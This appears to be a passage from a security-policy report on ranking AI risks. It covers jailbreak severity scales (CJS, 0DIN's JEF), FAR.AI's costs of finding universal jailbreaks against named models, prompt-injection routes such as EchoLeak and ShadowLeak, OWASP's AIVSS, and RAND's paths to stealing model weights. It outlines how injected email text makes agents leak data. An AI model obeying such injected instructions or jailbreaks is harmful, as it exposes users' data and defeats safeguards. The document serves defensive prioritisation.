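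The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. For example, the assessor may raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't block the jailbreak soon. The ban on lowering levels stops developers from downgrading jailbreaks in their own models, but it also prevents the correction of ratings that are too high. Suppose 100 jailbreaks all belong at CJS-2, and the scoring puts 20 of them at CJS-1, 60 at CJS-2 and 20 at CJS-3. A perfect assessor could correct the 20 underrated ones but not the 20 overrated ones, which would rank ahead of 80 equally serious jailbreaks. In CVSS v4.0, by contrast, threat information can lower a score but never raise it.

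### A baseline that moves

The same jailbreak can have a different CJS level at different times, even if the model does the same thing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a huge number of Java programs used. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

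This is the right comparison for a single developer choosing what to fix, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere reduces expected loss very little.

Comparing a jailbreak with the attacker's existing tools can go wrong when several developers do it. Suppose five companies' models have jailbreaks that give attackers the same help, and the assessors of each model count the other four jailbroken models among those tools. Each company can then say its own jailbreak adds nothing, and all five remain unfixed. Somebody has to value the five fixes together, as with two software flaws that give access to the same database.

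The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that a moving baseline can permit gradual "risk creep", while a fixed one could hold back a careful developer whose competitors are less careful.

Anthropic also has an interest in this rule. If its account of the June incident is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and would rate CJS-0. The rule may still be good, but outsiders have reason to want someone other than the model's developer to apply it.

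### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and 0DIN's formula

The Forum has since proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the scale is modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The Forum's members have reason to want a scale specifically for hacking, since all of them have published safety frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk (Frontier Model Forum, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

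0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula that anyone can calculate. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* defines the score as:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers. All four run from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%, so it scores 6.95.

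The inputs are easier to check than expert opinions about severity. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven automated measures that grade a model's answers from 0 to 100 in areas such as illegal drugs, biological threats and copyright.

But the formula gives every subject the same weight. A jailbreak that got perfectly accurate weapons instructions from only one of 31 models from five companies, and worked on no other subject, would score 3.5. One that got all 31 models to recite a copyrighted novel with 80% fidelity, and worked on nothing else, would score 6.4. A ranking by expected loss would almost certainly put the weapons jailbreak first.

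Adding the four parts can also overrate a jailbreak. One that worked on every model and every subject but produced only worthless answers would score 7.0, although its expected loss would be close to zero. In practice, 0DIN avoids this by setting a minimum quality for the answers it will pay for.

The same fact can also raise a jailbreak's score on one scale and lower it on the other. A jailbreak that works on more companies' models gets a higher JEF score, but it could get a lower CJS score if assessors reason that attackers can get the same help from any of those companies.

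### When adding scores means multiplying

Expected loss multiplies its factors, whereas CJS adds its scores. The two can still produce the same ranking, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers behind them:

log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*

If each point on every CJS axis triples a jailbreak's danger, ranking jailbreaks by their total scores gives the same order as multiplying the four underlying factors. A jailbreak with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 has a total of 7 and a danger of 3⁷ = 2,187 in some common unit. A jailbreak with four scores of 2 has a total of 8 and a danger of 3⁸ = 6,561, which is three times as great.

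Anthropic calls only the final levels "logarithmic in spirit". But if each level is several times more serious than the last, and the levels come from adding points, then each point must also multiply the danger by some factor.

Several of those factors also appear in expected loss. Capability gain and breadth relate to impact, ease of weaponization to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and discoverability to how many people could make an attempt. A CJS total could therefore approximate the logarithm of an expected loss. A CVSS score can't, because its impact and exploitability sub-scores weren't designed so that each extra point multiplies the danger by a fixed factor.

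The approximation works only if a point multiplies the danger by the same factor on every axis. Suppose each point of capability gain triples the danger, but each point of discoverability multiplies it by ten because ten times as many people have the technique. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability gets 27 × 10 = 270. One that scores 1 and 3 gets 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. Both total 4 on these two axes, but the second is about eleven times as dangerous. Anthropic could correct for this by weighting the axes differently, but it would first need to estimate the factor for each axis.

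Zeros also need special handling, because no number of points can represent multiplying by zero. CJS stops the assessment if the capability gain is zero, but it has no such rule for discoverability. A technique known only to the developer and a trusted reporter can therefore still reach a fairly high level from its scores on the other three axes. That level is reasonable if others are likely to rediscover the technique soon, but otherwise it is too high.

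To compare fixes, a developer also needs to know how much worse each level is than the one below it. Suppose a CJS-4 jailbreak takes 20 days to block and a CJS-3 jailbreak takes two. If CJS-4 is five times as serious, the developer should block the CJS-3 jailbreak first, since that removes twice as much danger per day of work. If CJS-4 is twenty times as serious, the CJS-4 jailbreak should come first. The priority changes at a factor of ten. "Several times" suggests a factor below ten, but it is too vague to settle closer cases.

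### What the total leaves out

None of the four axes measures how many people will try to use a jailbreak. Discoverability covers how many could get it, but a widely known technique may help with something that few criminals want to do. The axes also omit how often the developer catches people before they get what they need. Anthropic, for example, blocks requests and also monitors use of its models after the fact.

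These omissions can matter more than a whole CJS level. Suppose two jailbreaks have identical scores. A thousand people a year try the first, and monitoring stops 90% of them before they do any harm, so 100 succeed. Ten people a year try the second, and monitoring stops half of them, so five succeed. If each success does the same damage, the first jailbreak has twenty times the expected loss of the second.

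*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar criticism of tests that measure only what a model can do. It proposes combining them with an analysis of how attackers would operate and what damage they would cause. A developer is well placed to add some of this to a jailbreak score, because its logs may show how many accounts have tried a technique and how many of those it has stopped. These counts will miss users whose attempts looked innocent, and the logs can't show what people did with the answers.

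### What it costs to find a jailbreak

One part of the probability, how much an attacker must spend to get past a model's safeguards, is easier to measure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured this for the research nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and tried them on four leading models, using requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

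The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak can be converted into a probability. If each random try has the same small chance of working, an attacker who can spend *b* dollars on a model where the average cost is *c* succeeds with a probability of:

1 − e^(−*b*/*c*)

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | Average cost to find one | Chance with $100 | Chance with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
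| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 30% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Probably over $14,000 | Under 1% | Under 8% |

The $14,000 is an estimated minimum from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) for models where the researchers found nothing. The formula gives the chances in the last two columns.

To turn these chances into expected losses, a developer would multiply them by the number of people who want such help, the share who escape detection and the damage each would do. If 200 people a year each spent $100 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 60 would find a universal jailbreak. If monitoring stopped half of them, about 30 could use it.

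Attackers can also choose between models. Someone with $100 who would accept help from either Grok or Gemini would do best to spend it all on Grok, and would succeed 82% of the time. Fixing every weakness in Gemini would not change that rate, while fixing every weakness in Grok would lower it to 30%, the success rate against Gemini. The value of a fix therefore depends on how well other companies protect their models, assuming that the models give equally useful help.

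These costs also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. When experts chose how to combine the techniques, Timm and colleagues found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 500 tries. The experts found more jailbreaks than random testing did, but mostly where the safeguards were already weak. Across the ten pairings of model and area of harm, random and expert success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Cheap random testing can therefore show a developer where its safeguards are weakest, even though it greatly overstates what a skilled attacker would need to spend.

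The tests left out methods that adjust each prompt based on the model's last response. This may explain why they found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute found one within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS (2026). OpenAI may also have strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. At $200 an hour, six hours of one expert's time would cost $1,200, so the finding that random search costs "over $14,000" gives little reassurance about expert attackers.

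Once somebody has published a jailbreak, the effort needed to find it matters less, because the next attacker can copy it. The probability of an attack using it then depends on how many people see it and how quickly the developer blocks it.

Other tests measure the chance of getting a single harmful answer. In the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models, one attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. The true figures are probably lower, since a model that resists one attempt is likely to resist similar ones. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single answer is much less useful to an attacker than a universal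 jailbreak.

### For and against a CVSS for jailbreaks

Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Like a CVSS score, a jailbreak score can be ready the day someone reports the problem.

A shared scale would also help outside testers. Adam Gleave, the chief of FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these developers listen to reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. With a published scale, a tester could at least point to the score that the developer got wrong. A scale might also have narrowed the dispute in June to whether weaker models could do the same thing, which the government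 could have tested.

The main objection is that people may use the score for decisions it can't support, as many did with CVSS. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The company that deploys the model would have to adjust the score for this, and most organisations never made the equivalent adjustments to CVSS scores.

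CJS also covers only cyberattacks, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to fix a ransomware jailbreak or a biological weapons jailbreak first. Separate scales for each kind of harm wouldn't solve this unless level 3 meant the same amount of harm on every scale, which would require a common unit such as lives or dollars.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether different assessors give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. They would probably disagree sometimes, because judging "capability gain" requires knowing what every other available tool can do. There is also no public record of harmful jailbreak use that would allow a test like the ones comparing CVSS with EPSS.

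People also disagree about who should run the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws called AIVSS, which Resilient Cyber's author helped to found. But according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three developers hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight.

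Whoever runs the scale could make it much more useful by requiring developers to publish all four axis scores with each level, as FIRST requires for CVSS vectors. A company that deploys the model could then adjust the capability gain score for its own system, and a government could add its own estimate of how many attackers are likely to try.

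## Ranking prompt-injection routes

The danger of a prompt injection depends on what the model is connected to. The same hidden instruction might do no harm through an assistant that only summarises web pages, but a great deal through one that can also send email from a company's account. Defenders should therefore rank routes, each consisting of a source of text that outsiders can influence, an agent (a model that can use tools) that reads the text, and an action the agent can take. Ordinary bugs in the agent's software, such as the Langflow flaws, need their own entries in the ranking.

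### Expected loss for a route

The expected loss from a route over a year is:

attempts × success rate per attempt × permission × loss per misuse

Permission is the share of successful injections that the agent's access rights let through. It is 0 if the agent can't take the requested action and 1 if it can do so without approval. If a person must approve the action and would catch nine bad requests in ten, it is 0.1.

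Suppose the dental practice sets up an assistant that answers email, manages appointments and orders supplies. All the figures here are invented:

| Source of text | Action | Attempts a year | Success rate | Permission | Loss per misuse | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from anyone | Send out patient records | 20 | 1% | 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Email from anyone | Cancel appointments | 20 | 1% | 1 | $500 | $100 |
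| Suppliers' web pages | Pay a false invoice | 5 | 1% | 0.1 | $4,000 | $20 |

The practice has no good way to know the number of attempts or the success rate. But both figures should be similar for the first two routes, because they start in the same inbox and go through the same assistant. The order of these two then depends on permission and loss, which the practice can work out. Attackers may well make more attempts on the records, which would widen the gap.

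Routes can share a fix, as flaws in the same software library do. A better filter on incoming email lowers the success rate of both email routes. Removing the assistant's access to patient records protects those records from instructions in emails, web pages and any other source the practice connects later.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can send the same agent many emails. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

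1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making the agent ten times harder to fool gives little protection if an attempt takes no more effort than sending an email, because the attacker can get the same chance of success by making ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose one agent in ten falls for a particular attacker's text 10% of the time, and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on an agent chosen at random, the chance of a success is only 10%, because nine of the ten agents would resist every attempt. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

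Defenders can also stop an attacker partway through a series of attempts. If the security team notices 5% of failed attempts and blocks the attacker the first time it notices one, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 17% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts they planned. If a filter lowers the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 2%. A filter therefore helps much more when the team also watches for failed attempts.

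### What a laboratory success rate measures

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts the test allowed. Suppose one agent has a 2% attack success rate with a single attempt, and another has a 40% rate with 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, the second agent is more resistant, because its rate for a single attempt would be about 0.5%, and the first agent's rate over 100 attempts would be 87%.

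Even a well-described success rate is only one factor in the expected loss. It is measured after a tester has decided to attack, and most organisations may never face an attacker as persistent. If one company in a thousand does face one in a given year, a 40% success rate over 100 attempts means that a randomly chosen company has a 0.04% chance of being successfully attacked that year.

The tester may also know exactly which tools the agent has, or may test a model without the filters and approval steps used in a product. These differences make the laboratory rate too high for many real systems. The rate can also be too low if the test used a fixed set of known prompts and a real attacker would write new ones for the target. A laboratory rate is most useful for comparing two models or two filters under the same conditions.

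### EchoLeak: a critical flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a route through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider's email could make Copilot find other data and include it in a request visible to the attacker. The victim didn't need to click on anything. The title of a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the "first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit" in a working product. "Real-world" refers to the product, since the demonstration was controlled.

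Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS v3.1 score of 9.3 (critical), and NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to the vectors in the GCVE (2025) record, Microsoft judged that the damage crossed a security boundary and that the attacker could alter some data, while NIST judged that neither was true. The first difference raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second raises it to 9.3. NIST's vector is the same as the one for the dental practice's booking flaw, although Copilot may have access to a whole company's correspondence.

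CISA also changed its assessment under SSVC, the decision tree. It rated the technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025, the day Microsoft published the CVE, and "total" three days later, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

The flaw's EPSS score has varied far more:

| Date | EPSS score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 July 2025 | 0.13% | OpenCVE |
| 16 July 2025 | 0.37% | OpenCVE |
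| February 2026 | 0.65% (70th percentile) | exploitDog |
| May 2026 | 11.3% | OpenCVE |
| 16 November 2026 | 7.2% (94th percentile) | GCVE |

No one appears to have reported an attack in all that time. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says nobody had exploited the flaw and exploitation was "less likely". CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025, and OpenCVE's copy from May 2026 shows the flaw was not in KEV. The jump to 11.3% came before version 5 of EPSS, so the new model can't have caused it. More public discussion of the flaw might have, since EPSS uses such discussion as an input.

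A team that ranked its flaws by either score in November 2026 would have put EchoLeak near the top, even though the team had nothing to fix. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft had fully dealt with the flaw by the time it published the CVE, so the expected loss for customers was close to zero. Recording the official fix in the CVSS temporal metrics lowers the score only slightly. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw with the same vector, which still has a temporal score of 8.1 with a fix in place.

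A low EPSS score for a prompt-injection flaw might mean only that the sensors couldn't detect the attack, because an injected instruction can be ordinary language in an email that a model reads on somebody else's servers.

The victims might not notice an attack either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar route through ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that worked when a user had connected the tool to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. There is no evidence of a campaign against real users, but for hosted services like these, any evidence would have to come mostly from the provider's logs.

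### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to capture what CVSS misses about agents. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS v4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for the agent's capabilities. An assessor scores the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if a factor is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present:

| Factor | What earns a full point |
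|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in important systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | A wide range of signals from its surroundings drives its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and has weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
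| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions while running |
| Multi-agent | It works with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can alter its own tools or write and run code |

The score then takes two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

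The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection that gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. Its CVSS score is 2.1, which is low. The assistant gets one point each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a point for autonomy, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the final score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or high.

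When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or memory, instead of concentrating on a patch.

But following that advice barely lowers the score. In another example, an attacker uses an agent with powerful tools to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, the factor total is 9 and the AIVSS score is 9.9. Setting the tools factor to 0 lowers the total to 8, but the AIVSS score still rounds to 9.9. The assessor would have to lower the CVSS impact ratings to show that the agent had become safer. Strong mitigations can reduce a score by at most a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional.

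The AIVSS formula has no term for how often attackers try or how often they succeed, although OWASP says that the unpredictability of agents requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability". The threat multiplier comes closest, but it affects only the uplift. In the 9.4 example, a purely theoretical flaw scores 9.7 and one that attackers are already using scores 9.9.

OWASP sets the multiplier for a demonstration almost as high as for a real attack because prompt injections are often plain language, and AI can quickly turn a description into a working exploit. These are good reasons to think attacks are easy, but EchoLeak was easy and publicly demonstrated, and it still had no reported victims.

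AIVSS also makes the crowding at the top of the scale worse. Three of OWASP's ten examples are critical under CVSS, but seven are critical under AIVSS. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so those seven are tied. The scores crowd together because the formula raises each CVSS score part of the way to 10. With a factor total of 6.5 and the default multiplier, CVSS scores of 2 and 9 become 7.0 and 9.6.

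AIVSS can rank flaws in a different order from CVSS only if their factor totals, multipliers or mitigation factors differ, as they might between a cautious agent and a powerful one. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they only indicate order, but the AIVSS formula subtracts and multiplies CVSS scores, which have the same limitation.

### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP also ranks broad types of risk in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, and the 2026 edition was the first to use evidence from incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of each risk's ranking and a vote by practitioners for the other three-quarters. OWASP (2026) confirms that it tested the vote against thousands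 of incidents but doesn't give the weights.

Prompt injection ranked first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is possible because votes had three times the weight of incidents. If both were scored out of ten, a risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents would get 7.5 overall, and a risk with 10 for incidents would need more than about 6.7 for votes to overtake it.

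OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried, or if many succeeded without anyone noticing. The ranking depends on which explanation is right. If defences are working, a team should maintain them but may gain little from adding more. If attacks go unnoticed, the team needs better logs.

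Some of the 6,639 "incidents" may also have caused no loss, because a record in a vulnerability database shows only that a flaw existed. EchoLeak, for example, has such a record but no known victim. The leaders had reason to limit the data's weight, and they told ReversingLabs that they didn't want one noisy year to override practitioners' judgment. But the vote measures what practitioners worry about, so the list can't show which risk has the greater expected loss. It also can't help a team choose among its own routes, because most of them would come under the same heading.

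### Why cutting permissions can be worth more

"Excessive agency", which means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that votes and incidents match most clearly on this risk.

In the expected-loss formula, halving the success rate and halving the loss per misuse have the same effect when successes are rare, but their effects differ when attackers can try many times. Suppose a company's agent answers customers' emails and can read all 100,000 customer records. A leak would cost $10 a record, or $1 million. Attackers make 500 independent attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and the database can leak only once. The company could install a filter that makes the agent ten times harder to fool, or let the agent open only the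 record of the customer who wrote to it.

| Option | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 99% | $993,000 |
| Install the filter | 39% | $394,000 |
| Limit access to one record | 99% | About $10,000 |

The last figure assumes five successful attacks a year, each costing $10 for the record and $2,000 to investigate. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that with such a limit "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The agent is as easy to fool as before, but an attacker gains very little by fooling it.

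If attackers responded to the filter by sending ten times as many emails, the chance of a leak would return to 99%. With the limit on access instead, 5,000 attempts would raise the expected loss to only about $100,000.

The effect of a permission is also easier to predict. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out in the same article that a model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, so defences can make injection less likely but can't rule it out. The database can reject every request for another customer's record, even when injected text has caused the model to make one. The limit has to be enforced outside the model, in software that the injected text can't change.

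Restrictions also make the agent less useful. Suppose limiting an agent's access creates ten hours of extra staff work a week at $40 an hour, or $20,800 a year. For the company in the table, that cost is small compared with the more than $980,000 of expected loss that the limits remove. For the dental practice, it is about twice the $10,000 expected loss from the patient-records route, so a filter or an approval step might be a better choice.

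Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objects more broadly that an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own security gaps. This is a reason to consider which permissions an agent needs for that work, but it probably doesn't need access to every customer's record.

Some agents need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. A company can't stop a payments agent from making payments, though it can cap the amount or restrict the recipients. Once it has done that, the remaining expected loss depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed, and lowering their success rate may be the cheapest way left to reduce it.

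## Ranking paths to the theft of model weights

A developer can't take back stolen weights, so it has to close the paths to them before anyone uses one. It must choose which to close first, and it has almost no record of past thefts to guide that choice.

### What a thief gains

Most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

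The developer of a stolen model could lose customers. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor could serve the model at "negligible marginal cost".

Much of the harm from a theft could fall on people other than the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model, and that a rival country could erase years of technological advantage. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, a developer that counted only its own losses would value each fix at a tenth of its worth to society. This gap is an argument for outside rules, and RAND has outlined several ways to enforce them, from government standards for high-risk developers to an industry body that certifies firms.

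### Five classes of attacker and nine kinds of path

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 types of attack that could help someone steal weights. It also divided attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class:

| Attackers | Examples or resources | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | Skilled hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 |
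| Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to 1,000 specialists for several years, with up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The experts then judged how likely each class was to succeed with each type of attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. This table gives the highest of RAND's scores in each of its nine categories, for three of the classes:

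| Category | Amateurs | Crime syndicates and insiders | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising passwords and other credentials | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 5 |
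| Physical access | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In eight of the nine categories, a top-priority state operation has at least one attack that would work more than 80% of the time. A company with perfectly secure software would still be vulnerable to bribery and break-ins.

These scores can't go directly into an expected-loss formula. They apply to a target with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, and don't reflect how many attackers will try. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft may take several such steps. If it takes three independent steps that each score 4, the chance of completing all three is between 22% and 51%.

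The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, spying and what states can do. Public records can't settle those disagreements. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns against judging a path by what an attack would cost, which is how FAR.AI judged jailbreaks. A state that already has the tools and staff can attack one more company for much less than the full cost.

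### Why closing the best path may change little

Suppose a developer has three open paths to its model weights. A capable attacker would succeed 30% of the time through the first, 25% through the second and 5% through the third. The attacker will try once, using the best path still open. Another developer has the same three paths but faces three opportunists, each of whom knows a different path and tries only that one.

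| Paths closed | Chance that the capable attacker succeeds | Chance that at least one opportunist succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% |
| First | 25% | 29% |
| Second | 30% | 34% |
| Third | 30% | 48% |
| First and second | 5% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

Closing the first path lowers the capable attacker's chance by only 5 percentage points, because the attacker switches to the second. Closing only the second or only the third doesn't change the chance. Closing the first two lowers it by 25 points. The three fixes add up to 5 points when valued separately, but together they lower the chance by 30, so a list that values each fix separately can't show the value of a set of fixes.

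Each fix helps by itself against the opportunists, and a ranked list puts the three fixes in the right order. Many attacks on ordinary software are closer to this case, because attackers tend to keep using an exploit they already have.

Recalculating the list after every fix doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each path takes a month to close, and a month on some other project would lower the chance of an equally costly incident by 8 percentage points. A team with two months would choose the other project first, since closing the first path would lower the chance of theft by only 5. It would then close the first path, for a total reduction of 13 points. Closing the first two paths instead would have lowered the chance of theft by 25 points.

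Real attackers can often try more than one path. If the capable attacker could try all three, and the attempts were independent, the chance of success would be 50%, the same as for the three opportunists. Each fix would then reduce the risk on its own. But if every path is easy, closing one or two helps little. With three paths that each work 90% of the time, closing one lowers the attacker's chance from 99.9% to 99%, and closing a second lowers it to 90%. Going by RAND's scores, a company with basic security is in this position against a top-priority state operation.

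One fix, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the developer's network, can also cover several paths. Most attacks over a network end with the attacker copying the weights out, and the largest models take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work. A network limit also wouldn't stop someone from physically stealing the storage drives.

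### How security levels compare sets of fixes

RAND's security levels address this problem by specifying an attacker and listing everything needed to stop that attacker. A measure that blocks a particular attack generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with it. Under this rule, a developer defending against the capable attacker above would have to close the 30% and 25% paths but could leave the 5% path open.

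Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight, in case some layers fail.

The levels don't determine how much protection a developer needs. Expected loss can help with that, if the developer estimates it for whole levels. In this invented example, a theft by criminals would cost $1 billion and a theft by a state would cost $10 billion:

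| Level reached | Yearly chance of theft by criminals | Yearly chance of theft by a state | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 10% | 20% | $2.10 billion |
| SL3 | 1% | 18% | $1.81 billion |
| SL4 | Almost 0% | 4% | $0.40 billion |

Suppose moving from SL2 to SL3 costs $300 million a year and moving on to SL4 costs another $900 million. The first step removes $290 million of expected loss, slightly less than it costs, so it isn't worth taking alone. Together, the two steps cost $1.2 billion and remove $1.7 billion of expected loss, so the developer should take both.

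The levels are less useful for deciding which measures within a level to take first. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones matter most. RAND advises developers to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time to build.

The experts also disagreed about how well the higher levels would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, so going further would gain very little. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

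### Where developers stand and what thieves have taken

Several developers have promised to protect their weights better as their models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found such a commitment in every policy it studied. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, has recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that other developers have made no public security commitments.

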